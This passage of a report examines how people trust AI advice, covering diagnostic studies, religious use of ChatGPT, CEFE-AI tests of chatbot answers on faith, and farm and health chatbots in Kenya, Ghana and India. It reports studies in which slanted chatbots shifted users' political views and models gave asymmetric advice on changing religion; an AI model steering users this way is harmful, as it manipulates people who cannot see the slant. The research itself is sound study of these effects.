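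Such a system could still help radiologists, because real ones may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Suppose that a very experienced radiologist and an inexperienced one would each be right 75% of the time without it. On the figures in the table, the suggestions would help the experienced one on average if fewer than about 20% were wrong, and the inexperienced one if fewer than about 8% were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists, who have the most to gain from good advice, therefore need a more reliable system.

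Explanations help less than regulators hope. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, the drop was still 9.1 points. The American exemption for software whose reasoning doctors can review depends on doctors noticing when that reasoning is bad, which these clinicians mostly failed to do.

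Experts can also give good advice too little weight. Logg, Minson and Moore found that 70 professionals in American national security discounted advice so heavily that their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

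These were early models, and the doctors were often new to them. A more recent trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received accurate advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so this result depends less on the quality of the model than most results do. Better models could make doctors worse at catching errors, because a doctor who sees an error only once in several hundred answers gets little practice at spotting one.

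### Own side, other side or machine

In an experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues (2019), participants learned how well several advisers sorted coloured shapes and what those advisers thought about politics. For help with the shapes, they tended to consult advisers who shared their politics, even when others were better at the task. People might not show this bias with a chatbot that has no visible party. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek reported in *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* (2025) that people were more receptive to a message they disagreed with if they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it.

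If so, AI could mediate between communities that no longer believe each other. It could also be an effective way to spread one side's views to the other without arousing the usual suspicion. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had American Democrats and Republicans discuss political decisions with chatbots, some of which the researchers had given a liberal or conservative slant. People moved towards the chatbot's position even when it opposed their own party's. They would presumably have resisted a partisan human adviser more.

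But being seen as an AI is not always an advantage. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), researchers told some people that the chatbot discussing such beliefs with them was an AI, and told others that it was human. They concluded that the chatbot worked "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about policy and said it came from an AI, said it came from a human expert, or gave no source. They found no difference in how persuasive it was. The label's effect seems modest and seems to vary with the subject, and a good argument persuades people whatever the label.

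People also trust AI more when it agrees with them. Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people were more willing to act on an AI's moral verdict, and thought its procedure fairer, when the verdict fitted their existing beliefs. They describe this as motivated reasoning, but it could equally be ordinary inference, like that of the two communities in the earlier probability example. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how confident people were beforehand and check whether their trust changed by more than that confidence justified. The judgement about fairness is harder to explain as inference, because reaching a conclusion someone likes doesn't make a procedure fairer.

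Countries are harder to compare than parties, partly because the weight people give advice depends on how much they already know as well as how much they trust the adviser. Suppose Kenyans' estimates of a maize yield are typically off by 5 bags and Norwegians' by 10, while an AI's are off by 5. The Kenyans should give the AI a weight of 0.5 and the Norwegians 0.8. A researcher who measured those weights might conclude that Norwegians are culturally more trusting of AI, even though the difference comes from their knowing less about maize.

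Experimental games avoid this problem, but they measure how fairly people treat a machine, not whether they believe it. In 2025 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that Americans took advantage of an AI partner more readily than of a human one, whereas people in Japan treated the two much alike. Yet visitors to the temple in Kyoto found the human preacher more credible than Mindar, the robot preacher.

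### From one person's choice to a community's rule

These experiments can show how a label or prompt affects one person, usually alone at a screen, within an hour. In ordinary life, colleagues or neighbours may find out how someone used AI. A radiologist who overrules the AI and misses a tumour may have to explain it to her department, and a Skver Hasid who consults a chatbot is breaking his rabbis' ban. Participants in an online study face no such consequences, so they may accept or reject AI advice more freely than they would at work or at home.

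Researchers can study a norm in the laboratory by telling some participants that their bishop or their medical association approves of an AI system. The experiment would measure how people respond to a rule they believe exists, but it would not show how the bishop came to approve, who argued against it, or what happens to a priest who ignores the decision.

In 2025, OpenAI and the healthcare company Penda Health reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. They got little benefit from the tool at first, so Penda recruited respected colleagues to promote it, tracked whether clinicians dealt with the warnings, and rewarded those who did. Every clinician who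 had the tool was exposed to this campaign, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of being expected to take it.

To separate them, researchers would have to randomise whole clinics, congregations or villages, giving some the AI alone and others the AI with their leaders' backing. They would need dozens of each, for the same reason that fourteen days at a temple are too few. The experiment would also have to run until members started correcting one another, which may take years, and the model would be out of date by then.

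## Records of religious use and tests of what chatbots tell believers

Chatbot companies can study religious use from their records of what people ask, without recruiting participants. In October 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of religious requests to ChatGPT over the year ending that September, and put the number at more than 70 million a week. According to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026), nearly half were about Islam. The table compares each religion's share of the requests with Pew Research Center's estimates of the religious makeup of the world's population in 2020.

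| Subject of the request | Share of religious requests | Requests a week, roughly | Followers' share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 45% | 32 million | 26% |
| Christianity | 34% | 24 million | 29% |
| Hinduism | 4% | 3 million | 15% |
| Judaism | 2% | 1.4 million | 0.2% |
| Buddhism | 1% | 0.7 million | 4% |
| Everything else | 14% | 10 million | 26%, mostly people with no religion |

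About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, and 16 million were about practices and holidays. A similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity dealt with Bible passages, and another 13% dealt with worship, sermons or church practices. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter.

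These totals depend on what OpenAI counts as religious. ChatGPT users were already sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so 70 million is at most about 0.4% of the traffic. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, in The Economist, puts religious queries at about 5% of a public collection of chats. Part of the difference may come from who contributed those chats, but the two counts probably also use different definitions of a religious query. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how OpenAI recognises requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. OpenAI could easily classify a question about a solstice ritual as folklore.

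### What the requests don't show

People can ask a chatbot religious questions without trusting its answers. OpenAI's *How pastor Ben Palka uses ChatGPT* (2026) describes a pastor in Washington, D.C., who uses ChatGPT to get past writer's block and look for new insights in a biblical passage, but makes the judgements himself. Each of his questions presumably counts as a religious request, as does a question from someone testing ChatGPT because they expect it to get the Trinity wrong. Barna found that many pastors use AI to work on their sermons, but few would trust its spiritual advice.

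People who ask a chatbot about a religion may not belong to it. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some people could be learning about other faiths. A Christian nurse may want to know whether a Muslim patient can take tablets during Ramadan, and a pupil may have homework on the Five Pillars. The seasonal peaks suggest that many askers observe the holidays, but nurses and teachers also have more reason to ask at those times.

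The shares don't measure devotion either. Hindus are about 15% of the world's population, and India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, yet Hinduism accounts for only 4% of the requests. Islam may attract more questions because its law covers much of daily life in detail. Differences in who uses ChatGPT, or in how OpenAI sorts the requests, could also explain some of the gap.

Those 32 million weekly requests don't show that Muslims are ignoring their scholars' rulings against AI fatwas. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta objected to relying on AI for a fatwa, not to using it to find information, and its rulings don't bind Muslims everywhere. Most of the rulings allow asking AI what the schools of law teach about inhalers, but not acting on its answer to "Is my fast valid?" Both questions would fall under religious practices in OpenAI's analysis. To find out how many people rely on ChatGPT for rulings,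 OpenAI would have to count requests for a verdict on the user's own case, and then ask those users what they did next.

OpenAI nevertheless said that people were using AI "to deepen their understanding of their faith, not to replace it". A count of topics can't show people's motives or the effects on their faith, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to reassure religious leaders. More surprisingly, it also said that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", because that role belongs to individuals, religious leaders and congregations, a position that largely agrees with that of the religious authorities.

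### Whether chatbots mention religion at all

OpenAI's figures cover only what people ask ChatGPT, while the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) tests the replies. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) lists four member universities: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint, or Mormon), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish).

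Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether chatbots bring up religion when a user asks about an everyday ethical problem without mentioning religion. They asked 27 models 150 questions, such as how to save a marriage from infidelity or whether friends may lie to each other. They used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check the answers for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders. A suggestion to pray or to talk to a rabbi was enough for full marks.

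*Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* compares the models' answers with the expectations of 1,125 American adults. Each person rated whether they would expect the answers to ten questions to refer to religion, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". People expected religion in 45% to 59% of answers, depending on the topic, while the models mentioned it in 5% to 16%, with an overall average of 8.4%.

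That gap doesn't describe typical questions, or even typical questions about ethics. The researchers started with about 1.2 million candidate questions from 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. They used language models to keep only those for which an answer that ignored religion or spirituality would probably be incomplete, then filtered further by hand, leaving 205. They added 138 from members of the consortium and other religious sources, for a total of 343. From these they chose the 150 with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did, which makes the gap larger than it would be across all 343.

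Chance probably adds little to the gap. Each question's human average comes from only 32 or 33 ratings, so selecting the most mismatched questions also selects some whose ratings were unusually high by chance. This could inflate the human figure by about eight percentage points at most. The deliberate choice of questions affects the gap far more. That choice is legitimate if the aim is to find where models could improve, but users can't rely on the results to estimate how often an ordinary answer leaves religion out.

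The survey also presented its questions as ones that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", so the headline figures don't measure what people wanted from a chatbot. It introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have put religion in people's minds. The average rating was around 3, which meant "maybe". Baylor University's summary, that most people expect religious perspectives in such answers, is stronger than that. Very religious people expected religion more often, but non-religious people also gave middling ratings.

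A less publicised result is better evidence because it uses all 343 questions. The correlation between how much people expected religion and how much models mentioned it was 0.257, so differences in human expectation accounted for about 7% of the differences in how much models mentioned religion. Wingate and colleagues warn that expectations and behaviour are not on the same scale, but a model that brought up religion mainly where people thought it belonged should have produced a higher correlation.

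One of the paper's examples shows how hard the scoring is. A user says they have made a lot of mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4 recommends sorting the mistakes into groups, apologising where possible and, in serious cases, talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The judge gave this zero, although a spiritual advisor sounds like a religious leader. In another example, the model is asked how old the universe is and answers 13.8 billion years. A physics teacher would consider that answer complete, but it also scored zero, and by the researchers' measure 65% of people expected some religion in it. Because the rubric counts mentions of religion without assessing their quality, a chatbot could get full marks for telling a widow that prayer is useless.

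Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as relevant to abstract questions about death and meaning but neglect it in practical troubles. The paper contradicts itself on grief, though, listing it in one place among the topics where models mentioned religion more and in another among those where they mentioned it least. The choice of questions also reflects who was involved in the study. Of the 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, and none came from a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation.

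### Advice to someone changing faith

A second CEFE-AI study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tested how chatbots respond to someone considering a change of religion. A simulated user said that they had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn towards another and wanted the model's thoughts. The researchers used 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and tested all 182 possible switches from one group to another on 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored each of the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

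Israelsen and colleagues measure asymmetry by comparing a model's answers to people who want to join a religion with its answers to people who want to leave it. If the answers average 5 for joining and 3.5 for leaving, the asymmetry for that religion is 1.5 points. The model's overall score is the average of these differences across all 14 religions, ignoring their direction. A model would score zero if it encouraged every change equally or discouraged every change equally, and the researchers regard either policy as defensible.

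No model scored zero. On average, the models were warmer about joining than leaving the Catholic Church, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, while the reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. None of them openly urged anyone to convert. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while most of the others tended to encourage whatever the user proposed. Grok 4.20 was the most lopsided. It told one user that feeling drawn to a faith might be "what Christians call grace", and advised others not to rush.

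The religions involved explained 30% of the variation in scores, with 18% due to the religion a person would join and 12% to the one they would leave. Differences between models in overall warmth explained 15%, and differences in how particular models treated particular religions explained another 21%. These shares show that the pattern is real, but they don't measure how strongly it would affect a person. If most answers had scored between 4 and 5, religion could explain a third of the variation without changing the advice much. However, the researchers could draw four answers at each of the seven levels for people to check, so the scores did cover the whole scale.

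Six people rated those 28 answers, and GPT-5.4's scores were within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. It agreed with them less on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to tell users that their old and new beliefs were compatible. The paper reports that GPT-5.4 scored Gemini's answers as 0.8 points more encouraging than people did, but its explanation cites answers that people found encouraging and GPT-5.4 found discouraging, which would produce the opposite difference. The scale also assumes that joining one religion means leaving another, which is truer for Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses than for many Buddhists.

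An asymmetry is not necessarily a bias, and the researchers don't call it one, though the Religion News Service headline does. Rabbis traditionally discourage would-be converts to Judaism, so a model that did the same would be describing the religion accurately. Jehovah's Witnesses may shun people who leave, and a responsible adviser ought to mention that. The study didn't test how a hospital chaplain or a well-informed friend would answer the same 182 questions, so it's hard to say how much asymmetry a good answer should have. The test also gave the models no information about the user beyond the message, and people who are thinking of changing religion usually have more to say.

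Some religious communities would reject symmetry as a standard. A Catholic priest doesn't think joining and leaving the church deserve equal encouragement, and he would be failing at his job if he acted as though they did. Treating all moves into and out of religions alike is a reasonable rule for a company with customers of every faith, or for a secular state, but not necessarily for a religious community.

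### Whose assumptions a model carries

In the two studies, models rarely mentioned religion in advice about everyday life, but they responded less favourably to becoming an atheist than to becoming a Sikh, so the results don't support the simple complaint that chatbots have a secular bias. The models may have learned to be polite about religious commitment and to avoid raising it, as many people do at work. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more than the other models in the first study and treated religions least evenly in the second. A podcast from Sinai and Synapses has a section on why Grok "scored best", but that is true only of the first study, and a religious community that chose its chatbot by that result would get the one most likely to favour some religions over others.

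Neither study measures a track record in the usual sense. There is no agreed right answer to "Should I become a Catholic?", so the researchers can't count errors. But they can show a slant that individual users can't see. A person thinking of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses gets a friendly, balanced-sounding reply and doesn't know that somebody moving the other way gets a cooler one. Only a tester who asks both questions can find that out, so users depend on somebody doing it and publishing the results. Older tests show that such slants can be severe. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of GPT-3 in which 66% of the model's continuations of a prompt about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions.

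If a chatbot is biased about conversion, a community has reason to discount its advice on that subject. The bias is much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot can translate a Greek verb. Testing that kind of ability requires an answer key, and in religion the result can depend on who writes the key.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), by Farah Atif and colleagues, introduces FiqhQA, a test with a separate answer key for each of the four main Sunni schools of law and questions in Arabic and English. GPT-4o was the most accurate model tested, while Gemini and Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, were better at declining to answer when they should. Every model did worse in Arabic, although the sources of Islamic law are in Arabic. The models are old now, but the test's design lets Muslims judge a model by its track record. A follower of the Hanafi school can look up how often a model gets Hanafi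 rulings right without accepting anyone else's view of which school is best. The test also checks for one fault that Egypt's Grand Mufti warned about, overlooking differences between schools, though a perfect score would not resolve his objection about responsibility.

The 2025 Flourishing AI benchmark from Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, scored 28 models on seven aspects of a good life, including faith and spirituality. The best model got 72 out of 100, and faith was among the weakest areas. Low scores partly reflect mistakes and partly reflect answers that don't fit the designers' idea of flourishing, and someone with a different idea can't easily separate the two.

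Gloo also makes tools that monitor a chatbot and add guardrails to keep it "theologically aligned". Nick Skytland, who works at Gloo, calls them "harnesses". A church that uses one replaces a slant it doesn't know about with one it has chosen, which is more open if members know about the harness. But the church can't then treat the chatbot's agreement with its teaching as independent support, because the harness is designed to produce that agreement.

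### AI preachers and their audiences

Unlike people who type a question into ChatGPT, people who hear a sermon may not know that it came from software. In June 2023, more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in the Bavarian city of Fürth that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had created largely with ChatGPT. Avatars on a screen above the altar preached and led the prayers. Everyone there knew they were attending an AI service, and reactions were mixed. One woman found no heart or soul in it, while a pastor who had brought a group of teenagers was pleasantly surprised by how well it worked.

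For two months in 2024, visitors to a Catholic chapel in Lucerne could talk to an "AI Jesus" avatar through the screen of a confessional. About two thirds of the 230 or so who gave feedback called it a spiritual experience. They had all chosen to go in, and those who were moved by it may have been more likely to fill in the form.

Social media often lacks this openness. In November 2025 Father Mike Schmitz, an American priest with more than a million YouTube subscribers, warned his viewers about AI videos that imitated his face and voice. Those videos relied on the standing of a real priest, and anyone they deceived could at least check with him. Other videos show preachers who don't exist, whom nobody ordained and no congregation knows, so a viewer has no one to ask. A Protestant who compares such a sermon with scripture may find nothing wrong if the sermon is sound.

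View counts for such a video are not evidence that people accept AI as a preacher, because many viewers may think they are watching a man. A label would help only those who notice it, and many readers of labelled texts don't. The makers also have an incentive not to disclose the use of AI, since American Christians found the author of the same sermon far less credible when told that the author was an AI program. A viewer who liked a sermon and then learns that AI produced it still has the sermon's arguments, but loses whatever part of their belief depended on trusting the preacher.

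### The case for waiting until the user asks

Developers have good reasons not to have a chatbot raise religion unprompted. CEFE-AI (2026) itself quotes OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, as saying that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". A chatbot talks to people of every religion and to the quarter of the world's population who have none, and it usually doesn't know what a given user believes. Recommending prayer to a grieving atheist may seem like preaching at a bad moment, and recommending Christian prayer to a grieving Hindu is a worse mistake. Developers can also cite Pew's finding that most Americans want AI kept out of advice about belief in God, although advice about grief is not quite the same.

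Giving a believer a purely secular answer is also easier to correct than giving a sermon to someone who didn't want one, because the believer can add "I'm a Muslim" and ask again. This argument holds only if chatbots respond well once they know the user's religion, a question Wingate and colleagues leave for future research. The conversion study suggests that models are not even-handed when they discuss religion, which is another reason for caution.

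Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably worry about proselytising, but argue that a secular default isn't neutral. Without being asked, chatbots already suggest that people turn to friends, teachers and coaches for help, but they rarely suggest a priest or an imam. Someone who has drifted away from a congregation may not think to ask about going back to it for help. The researchers also found almost no mention of religion in the Model Spec or in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, so the models may have picked up this omission in training rather than from a deliberate policy. According to *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, religious groups are now trying to influence the companies directly. One person interviewed for it complained that secular humanism has influenced the companies far more than religious ideas have.

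The two sides are fairly close in practice. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A chatbot could, without preaching, include clergy among the people a grieving user might talk to, or ask whether faith matters to them. GPT-5.4 had already included a spiritual advisor in its answer about past mistakes. Developers face a harder decision about what the chatbot should say if the user replies that faith does matter and asks which faith is true.

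## Field studies in villages, Indigenous communities and language communities

Unlike a question about which faith is true, a question about maize pests is about a particular field. In a village, people tend to believe advisers they know, who know the place and will still be around if the advice fails. This is partly because a neighbour who gives bad advice has to face the people who took it, and partly because anyone walking past can see how the neighbour's own maize is doing.

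Trust can depend on more than acquaintance. *Does trust in the extension source improve learning outcomes?* (2024) reports an experiment in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe that measured farmers' trust with a game in which one player risks money on another's honesty. Farmers trusted government advisers more than private ones or fellow farmers, especially in Zimbabwe. A chatbot doesn't farm or have to answer to neighbours, but a government can back it or a neighbour can recommend it.

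### Farm advice and what farmers did with it

The non-profit organisation Digital Green built Farmer.Chat to answer farmers' questions by text, voice or photograph. The chatbot searches a library of vetted documents, such as crop guides and lists of banned pesticides, and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) is the builders' account of its launch in Kenya in October 2023. The chatbot's users included ordinary farmers as well as government extension agents, who each advise between 1,000 and 5,000 farmers, and lead farmers, who each pass advice on to 15 to 30 neighbours.

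In July and August 2025, the research company 60 Decibels phoned 450 Kenyans chosen at random from Digital Green's list of users of its chatbot, Farmer.Chat. According to the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 82% called the recommendations very trustworthy, and 66% said they had done something on the farm because of an answer. To test the second claim, interviewers who could see a farmer's last three questions but not the replies asked what the farmer had done. Analysts then compared the farmer's account with the chatbot's advice.

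The farmers' actions matched the chatbot's advice at least partly for 49% of the farmers and completely for only about 24%. The chatbot advised one farmer to set up a unit for rearing black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticide instead. Surveys that only ask people whether they followed the advice therefore probably overstate how many did. Even a complete match doesn't show that the chatbot caused the action, since a farmer may have planned it already or heard the same advice on the radio.

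Farmers in Kenya seem much less trusting in *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya* (Ng’ang’a, Grossi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres. In focus groups, 120 farmers in four counties rated AI-generated advice 1.58 out of 2 for clarity, but many doubted its source and preferred extension officers or local radio. The two results are compatible because 60 Decibels phoned only people who had used Farmer.Chat, half of whom had been to a university or polytechnic. Its sample therefore left out most of the people likely to distrust such a service.

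Farmers often check the advice before using it. One told 60 Decibels that he confirmed recommendations with the agrovet, a shop that sells farm supplies. The shopkeeper probably knows the local pests, but also makes money from selling pesticide. Other farmers compare the advice with what they already know. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports early results from user tests of Farmer.Chat in India and Kenya, in which trust rose when the advice fitted farmers' own experience and what existing advisory services told them. *Kissan-Dost* (2026), about a WhatsApp chatbot connected to soil sensors, found that farmers came to trust the chatbot partly because it reinforced their intuitions.

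Farmers can reasonably judge advice by whether it fits their experience, as the earlier probability example showed. But they would also trust a chatbot that only repeated what they already believed, and that would not improve their harvest.

Farmers may also believe advice and not follow it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including Farmer.Chat, and reports a survey of more than 800 of their users. Half of those who had not applied the advice said they could not afford or obtain what it required. The Gates Foundation funded the project, the German development agency GIZ ran it, and staff of both wrote the paper, but they had no obvious reason to invent this obstacle.

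Usage figures are even weaker evidence of trust, and some are hard to believe. *Grounding AI in practice*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute, reports that the chatbot received over 200 million queries from about 165,000 farmers in a year. That would be more than 1,200 per farmer, compared with about 20 in Singh and colleagues' paper.

### What a local expert adds

Some services put a person between the farmer and the chatbot. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for maize growers in Ghana. A farmer reports a pest, a language model drafts advice, and software checks the draft against a database of permitted pesticides. A local extension officer then approves or corrects the draft. The farmer learns that an officer has checked the advice and can press a button to call that officer.

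During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 drafts and made substantial changes to 19. Most of those changes concerned pesticides, such as adding the brand names that local shops sell or the amount to put in a knapsack sprayer. Others added safety warnings or ways to inspect the field.

The officer's name also gives the farmer an assurance that a more accurate draft would not, and that the developer of a general chatbot cannot offer, because the officer has vouched for this advice about this field. If the spray fails, the farmer can call to complain, and the officer has a job and a local reputation to protect.

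The builders surveyed 36 farmers who had tried the system at their workshops, and the farmers strongly agreed that an officer's approval increased their trust. Li and colleagues say this proves that automated advice is less credible, but the survey had no comparison group. They could have tested the claim by giving half the farmers the same advice without mentioning an officer.

An officer's approval is also only as reliable as the checking behind it. The 30 officers surveyed supported an average of about 1,480 farmers each, so an officer visiting five farms a day would need almost 300 working days to see them all once. To save time, the system can reuse advice that an officer approved for a similar case, as it did for about 60% of queries in a simulation. Unless someone checks the reused advice again, the farmer is relying on an approval given for someone else's field.

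*From agents to algorithms* (Krishna, 2026) reports the same weakness in a study that included 82 interviews in India, Sri Lanka, Kenya and Malawi. Farmers valued AI most when an extension agent or a woman entrepreneur from the village acted as an intermediary, but officers were certifying AI advice they could not verify, which eroded trust. Al-Sharif's rule that a mufti may not pass on an AI ruling he does not understand would help here too.

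### Health workers who ask a chatbot

India has nearly a million community health workers called Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). They are typically local women with a high-school education and a few weeks of initial training, and they visit pregnant women and newborns at home. The nurse-midwives who supervise them each cover several villages, and some have scolded ASHAs for not knowing basic facts.

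*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena et al., 2024) tested a WhatsApp chatbot with 20 community health workers (ASHAs) and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan for 107 days. The researchers came from Microsoft, Cornell University and Khushi Baby, a non-profit that works in the study district. They logged every message and interviewed 18 ASHAs and 10 nurse-midwives, chosen because they were active users.

The chatbot searches government guidelines and training handbooks for an answer, and GPT-4 puts it into words. If the chatbot finds nothing, it replies that it has no answer and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three have given relevant answers and most of them agree, it sends the ASHA their shared answer.

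This second stage mostly failed. The chatbot forwarded 264 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives agreed on answers to 19. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, by which time the ASHAs had usually found the information another way. Nobody paid the nurse-midwives for the extra work. Some thought the questions silly, and others did not want a record of what they didn't know. One declined to say how long a pregnant woman may safely walk, because it depends on the pregnancy and she might be wrong.

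The system also passed on their answers anonymously. An ASHA therefore got local knowledge but could not hold any particular person accountable for it, and a few nurse-midwives felt that pooling the answers reduced their own liability. The Ghanaian system instead names an officer, which gives the user stronger assurance but may make experts more reluctant to answer.

ASHAs often liked the chatbot because it was not someone they knew. One could not openly ask a male doctor about itching and discharge, but she could ask the chatbot. Another had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowded session and was relieved when the chatbot told her how to correct the mistake. But one was afraid to ask about domestic violence in case the question leaked and caused trouble for the woman's family. People in a small community may trust a neighbour's knowledge but not want the neighbour to know why they are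 asking.

### Trust in the chatbot or in whoever brought it

The chatbot's track record gave ASHAs good reason to trust it. At first they asked it things they already knew, or checked its answers against handbooks or with doctors and supervisors, and they checked less as it kept being right. In a pilot test, field staff judged 9 of its 299 answers inaccurate, and three of those errors came from inconsistencies in the official documents.

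They also had reasons that had little to do with AI. The chatbot's welcome messages named Khushi Baby and the state health ministry as partners, and one ASHA explained that "whatever the government says is correct". Khushi Baby had also supplied their phones and paid for their mobile data. A few ASHAs thought a person was writing the replies, and one had deleted a question about menstruation because she believed she was talking to the male field worker who had introduced the chatbot.

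People's statements about whom they would believe may not predict what they do. ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that they would lean towards the chatbot if it disagreed with a supervisor. But the only two reported cases where it contradicted an ASHA's existing belief both involved the same woman, the chatbot's heaviest user, and she kept her own view each time, once after her supervisor agreed with her. The researchers considered the chatbot right in both cases.

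*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) compared four versions of a health chatbot that appealed to social norms in different ways, and found that the framing strongly influenced how much ASHAs trusted it. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) warns, based on earlier research, that ASHAs may defer to AI even when it is wrong. If so, putting a ministry's name on a chatbot could be dangerous, because it would raise trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

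In Kenya, 90% of women and 79% of men called Farmer.Chat's advice very trustworthy. Women were more likely to have first heard of it at a training session (42% against 15% of men), and Digital Green ran some sessions only for women. 60 Decibels suggests that this personal contact may explain women's greater satisfaction. The women may have trusted the trainers as much as the software, or the training may have taught them to get better answers. Comparing women who attended with women who didn't would not show whether the training increased trust, because those who attended may have been keener on Farmer.Chat from the start.

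Small studies by a tool's builders can show whether people are able to use it, what they ask and how it goes wrong. They are especially convincing when they report failures, as Ramjee and colleagues did with the forwarded questions. They are poor evidence of how much people in general would trust the tool, because the participants know the organisation, often depend on it for other things and may not want to disappoint the interviewer. Builders can also be frank about a tool's weaknesses. Singh, the first author of the original Farmer.Chat paper, later wrote with High and Nemes in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (2026) that the tool still leans towards one-way communication with individuals, and that its full potential depends on making it part of social networks farmers already trust.

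Larger trials are under way. One, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), covers about 3,000 farmers in 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get the chatbot Farmer.Chat. It runs until March 2027 and measures farming knowledge, practices and income. The researchers have since added sessions for users to compare experiences in 100 of the Farmer.Chat villages, so the trial may show whether hearing about neighbours' results changes how people use the chatbot.

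*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) is comparing three groups across 317 villages until January 2028. In the first, extension agents learn to use a chatbot. In the second, they also introduce it to farmers. The third gets neither the training nor the introduction. The study will show whether it helps to have agents introduce the chatbot, but not whether farmers trust it more because an agent introduced it. Testing that would require a stranger to introduce the same chatbot in some villages. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, a trial in 240 Nigerian villages, measures trust in the advice as a main outcome, but it cannot compare AI with a human adviser because every farmer in it has access to the AI tool.

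### When there is nobody else to ask

Some people use a chatbot because they can't reach an expert. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says that over four weeks in late 2025, ChatGPT received more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. That figure is uncertain, because a table of messages by state adds up to about 555,000 for a sample month, roughly a quarter of what the weekly figure implies.

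OpenAI also found that seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If conversations were spread evenly around the clock, 63% would fall outside those hours, or 73% if clinics close at weekends. Since people sleep for much of the time clinics are closed, the result suggests heavy use in the evenings, but not that people would have asked a doctor if one had been available.

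Neither figure measures trust. In a case OpenAI describes, a woman in San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. Her family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found that it was high and went to hospital. OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen a story that ended badly, but this one shows how a user can act on a warning without relying on it completely, since her mother could quickly check it with a blood pressure monitor.

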